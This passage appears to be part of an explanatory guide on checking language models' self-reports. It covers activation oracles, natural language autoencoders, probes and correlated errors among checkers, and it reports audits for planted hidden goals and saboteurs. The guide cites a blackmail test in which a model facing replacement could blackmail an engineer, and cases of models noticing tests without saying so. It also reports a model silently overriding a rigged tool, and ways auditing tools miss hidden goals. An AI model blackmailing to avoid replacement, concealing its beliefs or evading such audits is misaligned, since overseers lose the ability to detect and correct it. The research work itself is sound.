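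Some oracles are also biased towards one answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On one test of whether a model was being sycophantic, an oracle's answers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. But its probabilities favoured "Yes" more strongly in the sycophantic case in 83 per cent of comparisons. Investigators who can see an oracle's probabilities should therefore use them rather than its answers.

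Torrielli and colleagues looked for a reliable way to tell a good answer from a guess, using four oracles that were right between 17 and 65 per cent of the time on the secret-word task. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. One oracle gave 100 for both a right answer and a wrong one, and its average rating was higher when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In those two examples, the count gave 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one.

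The best method was to give the oracle all 20 possible words and compare the probabilities it assigned to them. This raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it in one case. Investigators could check a claim about carrying the one in the same way, by listing several ways of adding and seeing which one the oracle gives the highest probability.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on where in the model investigators take the activations from. One oracle was right 41 per cent of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through, but only 6 per cent with activations from halfway. A poor answer may therefore mean only that investigators took the activations from the wrong part of the model.

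In June 2026 Bauer and colleagues published improved oracles. They wrote better training questions, trained on the target model's own text, used activations from five neighbouring layers, and added those activations more strongly. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The oracle's answers became more specific, so at first it invented more details. Later changes raised the score for avoiding invented details from 69 to 85 per cent. Bauer and colleagues say the new oracles are marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, but still often invent things.

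They also recommend a filter that needs no new training. An oracle on the secret-word task was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked it ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, it was right 94.3 per cent of the time, but they had to discard about four fifths of the cases. Like asking a model the same question repeatedly, the filter exposes guesses but not mistakes that the oracle always makes.

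### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's question can suggest an answer. A natural language autoencoder receives no question, so investigators can give more weight to a detail that appears in its description unprompted. It has two parts. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text z, and the reconstructor receives only z and tries to rebuild h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to reduce the reconstruction loss, the average of

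‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. If z leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor will tend to do badly. After initial training on summaries, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals, and this rose to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The descriptions can reveal things that other tools miss. For the model that exploited flaws in reward models, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned those flaws, even though the text used to train the autoencoder did not. This worked only with activations from just before the middle of the network. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's individual habits but not the flaws behind them.

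The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The share of false claims hardly changed as reconstruction improved. The method is slow because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so investigators have to choose which parts of a long conversation to examine.

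Investigators can use the reconstructor to turn a description into an intervention. In one test, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the descriptions that mentioned a reward, changed the word to "penalty", and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, it gave odd numbers much more often than it had before, and more often than when they added a random vector. This suggests the original descriptions captured something the model was using, although the behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

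### A good reconstruction can come with a false description

It is tempting to treat a low reconstruction loss as a sign that the descriptions are true. Denamganaï proved in October 2026 that it can't be a guarantee. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "copyright" wherever it now writes "trademark", and the reverse, and the reconstructor undid the swap before rebuilding the activation. The pair would do exactly as well as before, but anyone who read the descriptions would be misled. In symbols, if V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and s any consistent way of exchanging texts,

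(R ∘ s⁻¹) ∘ (s ∘ V) = R ∘ V.

The right-hand side is the original pair, so every score that depends only on how well the pair rebuilds activations stays the same.

The proof does not show that descriptions that reconstruct activations well are usually false, but an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, suggests that the problem arises in practice. They started one autoencoder on plausible descriptions and another on implausible ones. After training, the first accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the activations and the second for 68 per cent, but a language model judged about ten times as many claims plausible in the first autoencoder's descriptions.

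Denamganaï then measured how much the descriptions help someone tell a true account from a false one. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B, a language model wrote short true accounts of the conversation and up to eight false versions of each. The false versions changed one or two details, such as replacing shifting between realities with time travel in a story. A judge, also a language model, tried to pick out the true account using either the autoencoder's description or the transcript.

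Judges can sometimes spot the true account from its wording alone, so Denamganaï repeated each test with a description or transcript from a different conversation. This gave a floor, the score a judge gets without relevant evidence. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor)/(1 − floor).

With descriptions of Qwen's activations, for example, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. For Gemma, the gain was about 25 per cent. With the transcript, the gain was between 92 and 100 per cent.

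The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, most methods that used Qwen's descriptions or activations gained between 58 and 74 per cent. The difference comes from training, which rewards descriptions for giving the reconstructor the general topic of a conversation but not for ruling out false accounts that are close to the truth.

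Other methods of reading the activations did not solve the problem. The gain was 19 per cent with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7 per cent with the logit lens. The oracle could probably have done better, since Denamganaï gave it only one general request, "Describe this text.", and took the activations from a layer it had not been trained on. A private code between verbaliser and reconstructor was not the cause either, because a reconstructor from the other model's autoencoder did no worse with Qwen's descriptions than the one trained on them.

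The comparison favours the transcript in two ways. First, every false account contradicted something in the transcript, and Denamganaï kept only those that another judge could reject by reading it. Second, some of the missing detail may be hard to recover from a single activation by any method, since a linear probe gained only 17 per cent, and nothing reliable once the researcher had reworded the true account. But these claims were easy to check for anyone with the transcript. If descriptions are unreliable about these, investigators have little reason to trust their details about hidden states without other evidence.

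### Whether a hint caused an answer

Denamganaï's second experiment concerned the claim that a hint caused a model's answer, which can't be settled from the transcript. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, sometimes after a hint. The hint was a professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code, or information from unauthorised access to a system.

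To find out, Denamganaï also ran Qwen on each question without the hint. If Qwen chose B without the hint and D when the professor favoured D, the hint had changed its answer. Denamganaï also gave Qwen the same hint but with the professor favouring B, the answer it had already chosen without the hint. In both transcripts, a professor names a letter and Qwen gives that letter, so only the run without the hint, which none of the judges saw, shows which hint changed the answer.

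A linear probe could often tell the two cases apart. On two sets of questions, it scored the answer that the hint had changed higher than the other in 73 and 72 per cent of comparisons for Qwen, and 87 and 76 per cent for Gemma, where guessing would give 50. But the autoencoder's descriptions contained very little of this information, and none mentioned a hint for either model. Judges and other automatic methods gained at most 8 per cent from the descriptions, and at most 5 per cent from text produced by the logit lens or the oracle. The transcript didn't help much either. On questions where the hint was wrong, it gave a gain of about 17 per cent for Qwen and 4 per cent for Gemma, and this probably came from a judge's ability to guess how likely a model is to follow a given hint.

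Denamganaï had to remove a shortcut to get these results. A hint that changes the model's answer always points to an option the model would not otherwise have chosen, which is usually wrong. A judge who knew the subject could therefore say that the hint had changed the answer whenever the hinted option was wrong. On one set of questions, this rule would have scored 0.82 without any information about the model. Denamganaï made the rule useless by restricting the test to wrong hints.

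The labels may still contain some errors. Denamganaï counted an answer as the model's own when the hint pointed to the answer the model would have chosen anyway, but the model might have taken the letter from the hint. Similarly, it might recommend a washing machine because of its price even if it would have recommended the same machine for its quietness. Such cases would make the probe and the readers look worse than they are, but they can't explain why the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The test also covered only two models and one token position, which Denamganaï chose because the probe worked best there.

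If investigators can run the model again, removing the hint is a better test of what caused the answer than any of these readers. The probe is useful when they can't rerun it, for example when they have recorded activations but no longer have the model.

### Matching the source to the claim

Investigators often need a source that takes little compute to find a lead, and an intervention to test it. They should also check what a source reports when it has no relevant evidence, as Denamganaï did by swapping conversations. If an oracle reports carrying even when given activations from a request for a poem, its report of carrying in a sum is not evidence that the model carried. Most activation readers start as copies of the model under study, so they may agree with it partly because of what they share.

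| Type of claim | Most informative source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in the conversation: "The user asked for the cheapest one" | A second model that reads the transcript | It cannot detect anything the text leaves out |
| What a state contains: "I am thinking about bread" | A probe, or an oracle that chooses from a list | The model may not be using the information |
| What caused an answer: "I chose B because it was cheaper" | Many runs with and without the supposed cause | A second cause may have been enough to produce the same answer |
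| How the model reached an answer: "I carried the one" | Circuit tracing, then an intervention on the main steps | The trace may miss part of the computation |
| A standing preference: "I care more about price than noise" | Choices over many runs in ordinary conditions | The model may behave differently if it suspects a test |
| A hidden goal: "I want a high score from the grader" | Autoencoder descriptions for leads, then behaviour where the goal and the user's wishes conflict | The goal may show only in rare situations |
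| A feeling: "I am in pain" | A probe for the state and an intervention to show what it does | No accepted test shows whether the state feels like anything |
| An absence: "I have no hidden goals" | Several kinds of search that have found planted goals in other models | A real goal may differ from the planted ones |

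## Fourth step: find out what the sources share with the model

Two callers who name the same man may have talked to each other, but they have separate memories. The sources used to check a language model often share more with it than that. An activation oracle, for example, usually starts as a copy of the model whose activations it interprets. Police practice is little help with this kind of overlap, which comes from copying rather than from contact between sources. Even with MI5's double agents, or suspects who had learned the facts of a crime from detectives, an investigator could have asked who had spoken to whom.

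Two sources have a shared origin when they have weights, architecture, training data or labels in common that can give them the same errors. Investigators can also give sources the same evidence, such as the same activations or prompt. In either case, a source can repeat a model's false report for the same reason the model made it.

### What a copy already knows

A copy of a model contains roughly the same knowledge as the model, so it can answer questions about the model's activations from its own stored knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two early kinds of activation reader on a standard exercise. In one task, the target model receives the name of a country, and the reader has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and reader, the better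 method was right 64 per cent of the time across six such tasks. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the text but no activations did equally well.

The researchers then invented people and trained the target on their biographies, which the reader had never seen. The reader gave the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time when the details fitted the stereotypes attached to each name, and 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. It was never right when they made up the countries and foods as well.

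They also tried the reverse, with a reader that had learned the invented facts and a target that had not. Given the target's activations for a person's name, the reader named that person's favourite food 45 per cent of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from. The answers came from what the reader had learned, but an investigator would have taken them for the target's knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues later built activation oracles that recovered some facts only the target had learned, so a reader's answers aren't limited to what it learned in its own training. But an investigator can't tell from a single correct-looking answer whether it came from the target's activations or from the reader's training.

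### An oracle that learned not to report a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle gets worse when it is trained on the model investigators suspect. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model hints at a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the versions with a secret. All the oracles started from the same original model and had the same training questions, so they differed only in which model's activations they learned from.

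| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the secret word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still identify the word from the matching oracle's own activations far more often than chance, so the word had not disappeared. When the researchers undid the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 only, the probability that it would name the word rose again. When they tested a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and the moon oracle did the reverse.

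Bersia and Gaintseva did not establish exactly how this blind spot arises. One plausible reason is that the word was present throughout the oracle's training, so mentioning it never helped to answer a question. A hidden goal might also be present throughout training. Two oracles trained on the suspect model's activations could then agree that nothing is unusual because of how they were trained. Asking them repeatedly might not expose the problem, because the oracles were often confident in their wrong answers.

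The experiment used one fairly small model and five words, and the gap was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word. Still, the oracle trained on the original model did best. This suggests that investigators who suspect a certain stage of training gave a model a goal should train at least one reader on a version from before that stage.

### Descriptions that another model wrote

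Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their natural language autoencoders on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The summaries had a recognisable style, with short paragraphs under bold headings, which persisted through the rest of training. For the Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the initial weights and the first training data both came from Claude models.

Inherited content can mislead, though an inherited style does little harm. In the experiment by Zhang and Turner that Denamganaï describes, Claude wrote deliberately false starting descriptions for one of the two autoencoders. After training, that autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the standard one, but a language model still judged 99.3 per cent of its statements implausible, compared with 92.4 per cent of the standard one's.

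Training removes some of what a reader inherits. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, it soon vanished, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation. False statements about the text lasted longer. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. Two autoencoders that start from the same model's guesses could therefore agree because of those guesses, and their reconstruction scores would not reveal it. Probes can likewise agree because of a shared source if one language model labelled all their training examples.

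### Models that learned from the same text

A second language model that reads the transcript may share no weights with the first, but it has probably learned from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points to that rate, and coming from the same company added about 7.

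You can't always tell from the companies' names what two models share. On another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with three ordinary language models that reason before answering. All five graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same criteria. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, was most confident about, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the models' errors were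 independent, about 50 per cent would have. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent.

Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. Human graders can follow conventions that nobody wrote into the criteria, and every machine given only the criteria would differ from them in the same way. The Decider is also less independent than its design suggests, since its makers built it by further training a Qwen language model.

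### The same activations and the same prompt

Sources with different origins can still fail together if investigators give them the same evidence. In Denamganaï's test of whether a hint had caused an answer, autoencoder descriptions, the logit lens and an activation oracle all used activations from one position in the text. None of them helped a judge much, although a probe at that position could often detect whether the hint had caused the answer. An investigator without the probe might have counted the three results as separate failures to find an effect. If the information had been at another position, the probe would have missed it too. Investigators should therefore vary the layer and the token as well as the tool.

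The prompt can have the same effect, even on a source that is never given the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a model to rebuild a prompt from the activations the prompt had produced. When the model was given the activations for every token, answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate on most tasks as the activation reader's own answers. A reader can therefore pick up the words of a conversation from the activations. If Claude has already written that it carried the one, a reader might report carrying only because those words are in the text.

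The remedy is to take the activations from before the model wrote its explanation. For 36 plus 59, that means using only activations from the tokens up to the answer. Investigators should also remove the explanation from any transcript they give to a second model.

### Fifteen models judge the same claims

These routes show how sources could come to share errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often they do, and whether more distant sources help, using 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged true and false statements from five datasets. The researchers took two verdicts from each model, one from its yes-or-no answer and one from a linear probe on its activations. They then paired the models and counted how often both accepted the same false statement.

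At first, pairs of answers falsely agreed on 30.2 per cent of false statements, largely because the models said yes too readily. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting the answers so that each model accepted as many statements as its probe did. Pairs of answers then falsely agreed on 13.3 per cent of false statements, and pairs of probes on 9.1 per cent.

Probes did better because they were more accurate, not because they were more independent. The overlap that would occur by chance fell from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent, but the extra overlap from correlated errors fell only from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent. The correlation was slightly higher for probes (0.28) than for answers (0.25). The comparison also favours the probes, which had trained on labelled statements, while the models answered without any examples. With probes, false agreement halved on a set of popular misconceptions but did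 not change on simple factual statements.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to choose a checker from another model family. Using the same kind of probe, they found an average error correlation of 0.36 for two models from one family and 0.26 for models from different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8 per cent within families to 8.9 per cent across them, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family.

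Part of the reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. Also, two of the five families had only one model each, and these two rather inaccurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, pairing models from different families still lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by about a point with one kind of probe and not at all with the other.

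Shared training examples made little difference. Both probes in a pair had been trained on the same labelled statements, so the researchers refitted them on separate halves of the data. The correlation fell by 0.04 for one kind of probe and did not fall for the other, and false agreement stayed the same. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that some statements are hard for every model, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's students. The statements they tested were about the world rather than a model's own workings, so these percentages may not hold for self-reports.

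### Contradictions that need no answer key

Counting false agreements normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some without that knowledge. They paired each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asked each source about the two separately. Exactly one statement in each pair is false, so if two sources both accept both statements, they have agreed on a false one.

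The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which both sources accept both statements. It can never exceed the rate of false agreement. Suppose two sources judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The floor is then 6 per cent, and the rate of false agreement is 10 per cent. In the other 4, the sources accept the false statement and reject the true one. Their verdicts are wrong but consistent, so without an answer key they look just like correct ones.

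Investigators cannot find these shared reversals from the verdicts alone. Swapping which statement in a pair is true would turn a shared reversal into a correct agreement without changing any verdict. The floor is therefore the highest lower limit that investigators can prove without labels or further assumptions. In the experiments, it accounted for between 30 and 78 per cent of false agreement for the models' answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5 and 77 per cent for probes. A source trained to be consistent will seldom contradict itself, so its floor can be close to zero even if it shares many errors.

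For a self-report, investigators could ask each source whether the model carried a one and, separately, whether it did not. They should not pair "the model carried" with "the model estimated", because a model could do both or neither, so accepting both statements would prove nothing. Some oracles have the opposite bias and answer no to everything. If two sources each reject both statements in a pair where one must be true, both have missed the true one.

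### Why a reader needs some kinship

A model with a different training history may be unable to read the activations at all, because they are lists of numbers with no published key to their meaning. The reader least like the model is therefore not necessarily the best. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it scored zero on currencies, compared with 79 per cent for a reader built from Llama.

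Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared several models as readers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each reader to describe what kind of text a pattern of activity responds to, then scored how well the descriptions predicted the real activity, with 100 as a perfect score. On ordinary activations, the reader built from Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 49.7, the one from its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and the one from Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6, but this rose to 33.8 when the researchers first taught it to translate between the two models' activations, so its low score was at least partly a translation problem.

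The advantage extended to the causes of a model's answers. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted correctly in 83 per cent of cases whether and how removing a hint would change its own answer. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, predicted the effect on Qwen's answers correctly in 58 per cent. Models' ordinary explanations may also reflect this advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced each model's explanation of an answer with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the unrelated model was stronger.

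So sharing structure with the model can make a source more accurate, which also reduces false agreement. Shared structure does harm only where it produces shared errors, and it doesn't always produce them. In one experiment, Denamganaï used a Qwen model to write the true and false accounts, and worried that a judge from the same family would favour that model's wording. Judges from the Qwen family scored no better than a judge from another company.

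The reader's value as a check therefore depends on whether it shares the cause of a particular mistake. A copy of Llama has no ready-made explanation of which texts activate an obscure pattern in Llama, so on that question its similarity to the original helps and does little harm. But it has the same schoolbook explanation as the original of how people add two numbers. Bersia and Gaintseva's base oracle was similar enough to the models with a secret to read their activations, and it had not learned from them. That combination is useful but probably isn't available for carrying the one, because the same early training taught the model both to add and to describe addition. Li, Guo and colleagues themselves say that, when the stakes are high, investigators must check trained explanations with more rigorous methods, such as experiments on the model.

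### How to measure shared errors

Investigators can settle most of this by testing their sources on self-reports already known to be true or false. They need some of each, all of the same kind as the report in dispute. These should come from conversations in which researchers planted a behaviour, injected a concept, or ran the model with and without a hint.

The false statements should be the model's own false reports. Gorbett and colleagues used ready-made statements, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges what another has written. A source might reject nine in ten arbitrary false statements about a model's reasoning and still accept half of the model's own. Investigators can measure the difference by adding equally detailed false statements that the model did not make. If a source accepts the model's false reports much more often than these, it probably shares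 some of the model's errors.

Each source should then judge every case separately, without seeing the other sources' verdicts. Suppose an oracle and a second language model check 400 false self-reports, with these invented results:

| | Second model accepts | Second model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle accepts | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Oracle rejects | 18 | 322 | 340 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

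The oracle accepts 15 per cent of the false reports and the second model accepts 12 per cent. If their errors were independent, they would have about 7 of them in common (1.8 per cent of the false reports), but they have 30. The correlation between their errors is 0.49. A similar table for the true reports would show whether the two sources also miss the same ones, which matters when investigators want to rely on both sources finding nothing.

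More cases give a more precise estimate of the rate of false agreement. With 30 joint errors in 400 cases, the true rate is probably between 5 and 10 per cent. With 3 in 40, it could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 per cent. A small test that finds no joint errors is therefore weak evidence of independence.

To find the cause of a correlation, investigators can change one shared factor and repeat the test. They can refit a probe on different examples, train an oracle on an earlier version of the model, or start an autoencoder from another company's descriptions. Denamganaï ran a test of this kind by swapping the reconstructors of two autoencoders. The swap did not harm Qwen's descriptions, but the results for Gemma's were mixed. Gemma's descriptions did 12 percentage points better with their own reconstructor than with the other one, but 18 points worse when the true accounts were reworded.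 The particular way a reconstructor had learned to interpret its partner's descriptions therefore had some effect in one of the two autoencoders, but not consistently.

If the correlation persists after every change, the cases may be hard for all the sources. Knowing this helps in choosing new sources, but it doesn't restore the agreement's value as evidence, because shared errors mislead investigators as much when they come from a hard question as when they come from a shared ancestor.

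### From the nearest source to the farthest

Before they have such measurements, investigators can make a rough start by ranking sources by how much they share with the model.

| Source, from nearest to farthest | What it shares with the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself, asked again | Everything except chance in the choice of tokens |
| An oracle or autoencoder built from a copy | Weights, training text and activations |
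| A model from the same company that reads the transcript | Much of the training text, often the architecture, and the prompt |
| A model from another company that reads the transcript | Public training text and the prompt |
| A probe with labels from experiments | The activations |
| A rerun with a changed input or altered activations | The model's behaviour, but not its description of that behaviour |
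| Records of the training data or of what researchers planted | Nothing that the model computed or wrote during the conversation |

The order depends on how investigators use each source. A probe drops several places if a language model wrote its labels, because it can then learn that model's mistakes. An intervention moves closer if investigators use an autoencoder's description to choose what to change. Sources also need to be accurate, since even a distant one is useless if its results are no better than guesses.

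Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed one lead from near the top of this list to the bottom. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In one conversation, the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data, whose contents did not depend on what the autoencoder wrote, and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

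## Fifth step: combine the evidence and decide what it supports

The faulty training examples explained why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian. Most claims about a model's internals have no such record to support them, so investigators have to combine several imperfect sources and decide whether the combined evidence is strong enough to act on. Anthropic's researchers had to do this for other findings about the same model.

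### How Anthropic checked its readings of Claude Opus 4.6

In one test, a user asked the model to do a simple sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with circuit tracing and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and that these features influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did.

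The two methods work differently, so their agreement is good evidence that the model used a stored answer. But some of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception, and the trace provided no evidence about deception. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone, because deception came up only at the token where the model gave its answer. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the autoencoder alone.

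It was harder to check whether the model suspected that it was being tested, because nobody can look up what it believed. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check for this suspicion, the researchers changed conditions that should raise or lower it and looked at whether the descriptions changed too.

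They took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and generated a description for each token. If an automated grader found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Some figures in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| What the researchers compared or changed | What the descriptions showed |
|---|---|
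| Tests and real use | Awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and 26% on a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real chats |
| An activation pattern for being tested, which they added or subtracted | More awareness with the pattern added and less with it subtracted, on all six tests |
| Test prompts, which Claude rewrote to look more realistic | The same or less awareness on all 11 tests, though several differences could be chance |

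Awareness of being tested exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. The descriptions therefore contained information missing from the model's text.

But all three comparisons used the same autoencoder and the same grader, so they are three tests of one source. Each change could also have affected the descriptions without affecting what the model believed. Benchmark problems have a recognisable format, and some descriptions named the benchmark. The researchers added the pattern for being tested at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so a working autoencoder should have detected it whether or not the model used it.

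The descriptions also missed some of the model's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, they showed it less often than the model's written reasoning did, and even tokens next to an explicit mention of testing produced descriptions that didn't mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

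The model's behaviour is a more independent source. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts. This suggests that the representations affect its behaviour, but suppressing them may also disturb the model in other ways. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on a later model, notes that Anthropic also suppressed meaningless patterns as a control, and that suppressing one of them reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as suppressing the real representations did.

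Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a test as a test without saying so. It doesn't establish how often this happened or how much it changed the model's behaviour.

### A search for a planted goal

Researchers can test a whole investigation by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues did this with the model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. They recruited four teams who did not know the hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it when they could only converse with the model.

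The three successful teams were not fully independent, because they searched the same training data, which included invented documents about the flaws. This did little harm, since the documents recorded what the researchers had planted and did not depend on anything the model wrote. The result suggests that access matters more than the number of investigators, although one team's failure is only weak evidence that conversation is never enough.

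People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it many times. One agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

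Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had agents play without the training data. Agents with an autoencoder won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3 per cent. The autoencoder began as a copy of the suspect model, so it had also learned about the flaws. When its descriptions mention them, they are good evidence that the suspect model had learned about the flaws, but weaker evidence that the model was using this knowledge when it added chocolate to a recipe.

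The agents sometimes did worse with more evidence. Those given all the training data did worse than those given only the text from the first stage of training, because they mostly searched the later stages and the documents were in the first. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *AuditBench*, with the 56 test models on which other researchers later tried the introspection adapter. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. A tool that generated many varied prompts raised this to 58.0 per cent, but one meant to steer the model towards honesty lowered it to 22.3 per cent.

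Some tools gave accurate clues when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. The agent used the tools too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from them. The error rates of separate tools therefore don't give the error rate of an investigation. Measuring that requires testing the tools together with the person or agent who combines the evidence.

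Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Even for saboteurs like these, three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

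### When the sources disagree

*Don't Ask* is a good example of two checks that support different conclusions. The researchers trained probes for four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 100 conversations with each model, they asked it at every turn to rate each state from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was. Steering a model along the direction a probe had found moved the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

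When the researchers compared each rating with all four probes, the probe for the state being rated was the best match in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Picking a probe at random would give about 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the probe for interest and only 0.10 with the probe for wellbeing. Without this comparison, an investigator would conclude that the ratings measure the states.

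Asking a model to rate its state changed the probe's score by about three standard deviations, and so did asking how long its last answer had been. An investigator would want to know about the model's state during the conversation, but the ratings were more closely related to its state after the question.

The probes could also be wrong. They passed two separate checks, but they may measure the feeling the text expresses rather than a state of the model. Investigators should look for a narrower claim that fits both results, rather than average them or choose the one they prefer. Here, the ratings depend on emotional information in the activations, but a rating of 8 for happiness is poor evidence that the model was happy a moment earlier.

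Sources can also differ because they detect different things. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai compared a model's self-reports with an activation oracle and an autoencoder. With Qwen2.5-7B, the self-reports showed the most awareness of being tested, while the oracle and the autoencoder detected it in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. The oracle once based its answer on a "structured format" and a "specific layer", which apparently came from the placeholders in its prompt. Bai suggests that such methods may disagree because they capture different parts of one computation, because they reflect different mechanisms behind the same behaviour, or because some of their answers have little connection with the computation.

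A description that leaves out a claim does not contradict it. Bai had another language model write questions about stories that Qwen2.5-7B had produced, such as whether a lighthouse was old. More than 95 per cent of the questions had no answer in the autoencoder's descriptions of the prompts for those stories. If a description does not mention a hint, that is evidence that the model did not use it only if descriptions usually mention the hints that models use. In Denamganaï's tests, the descriptions never mentioned the hints that models used.

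### A checklist for self-reports

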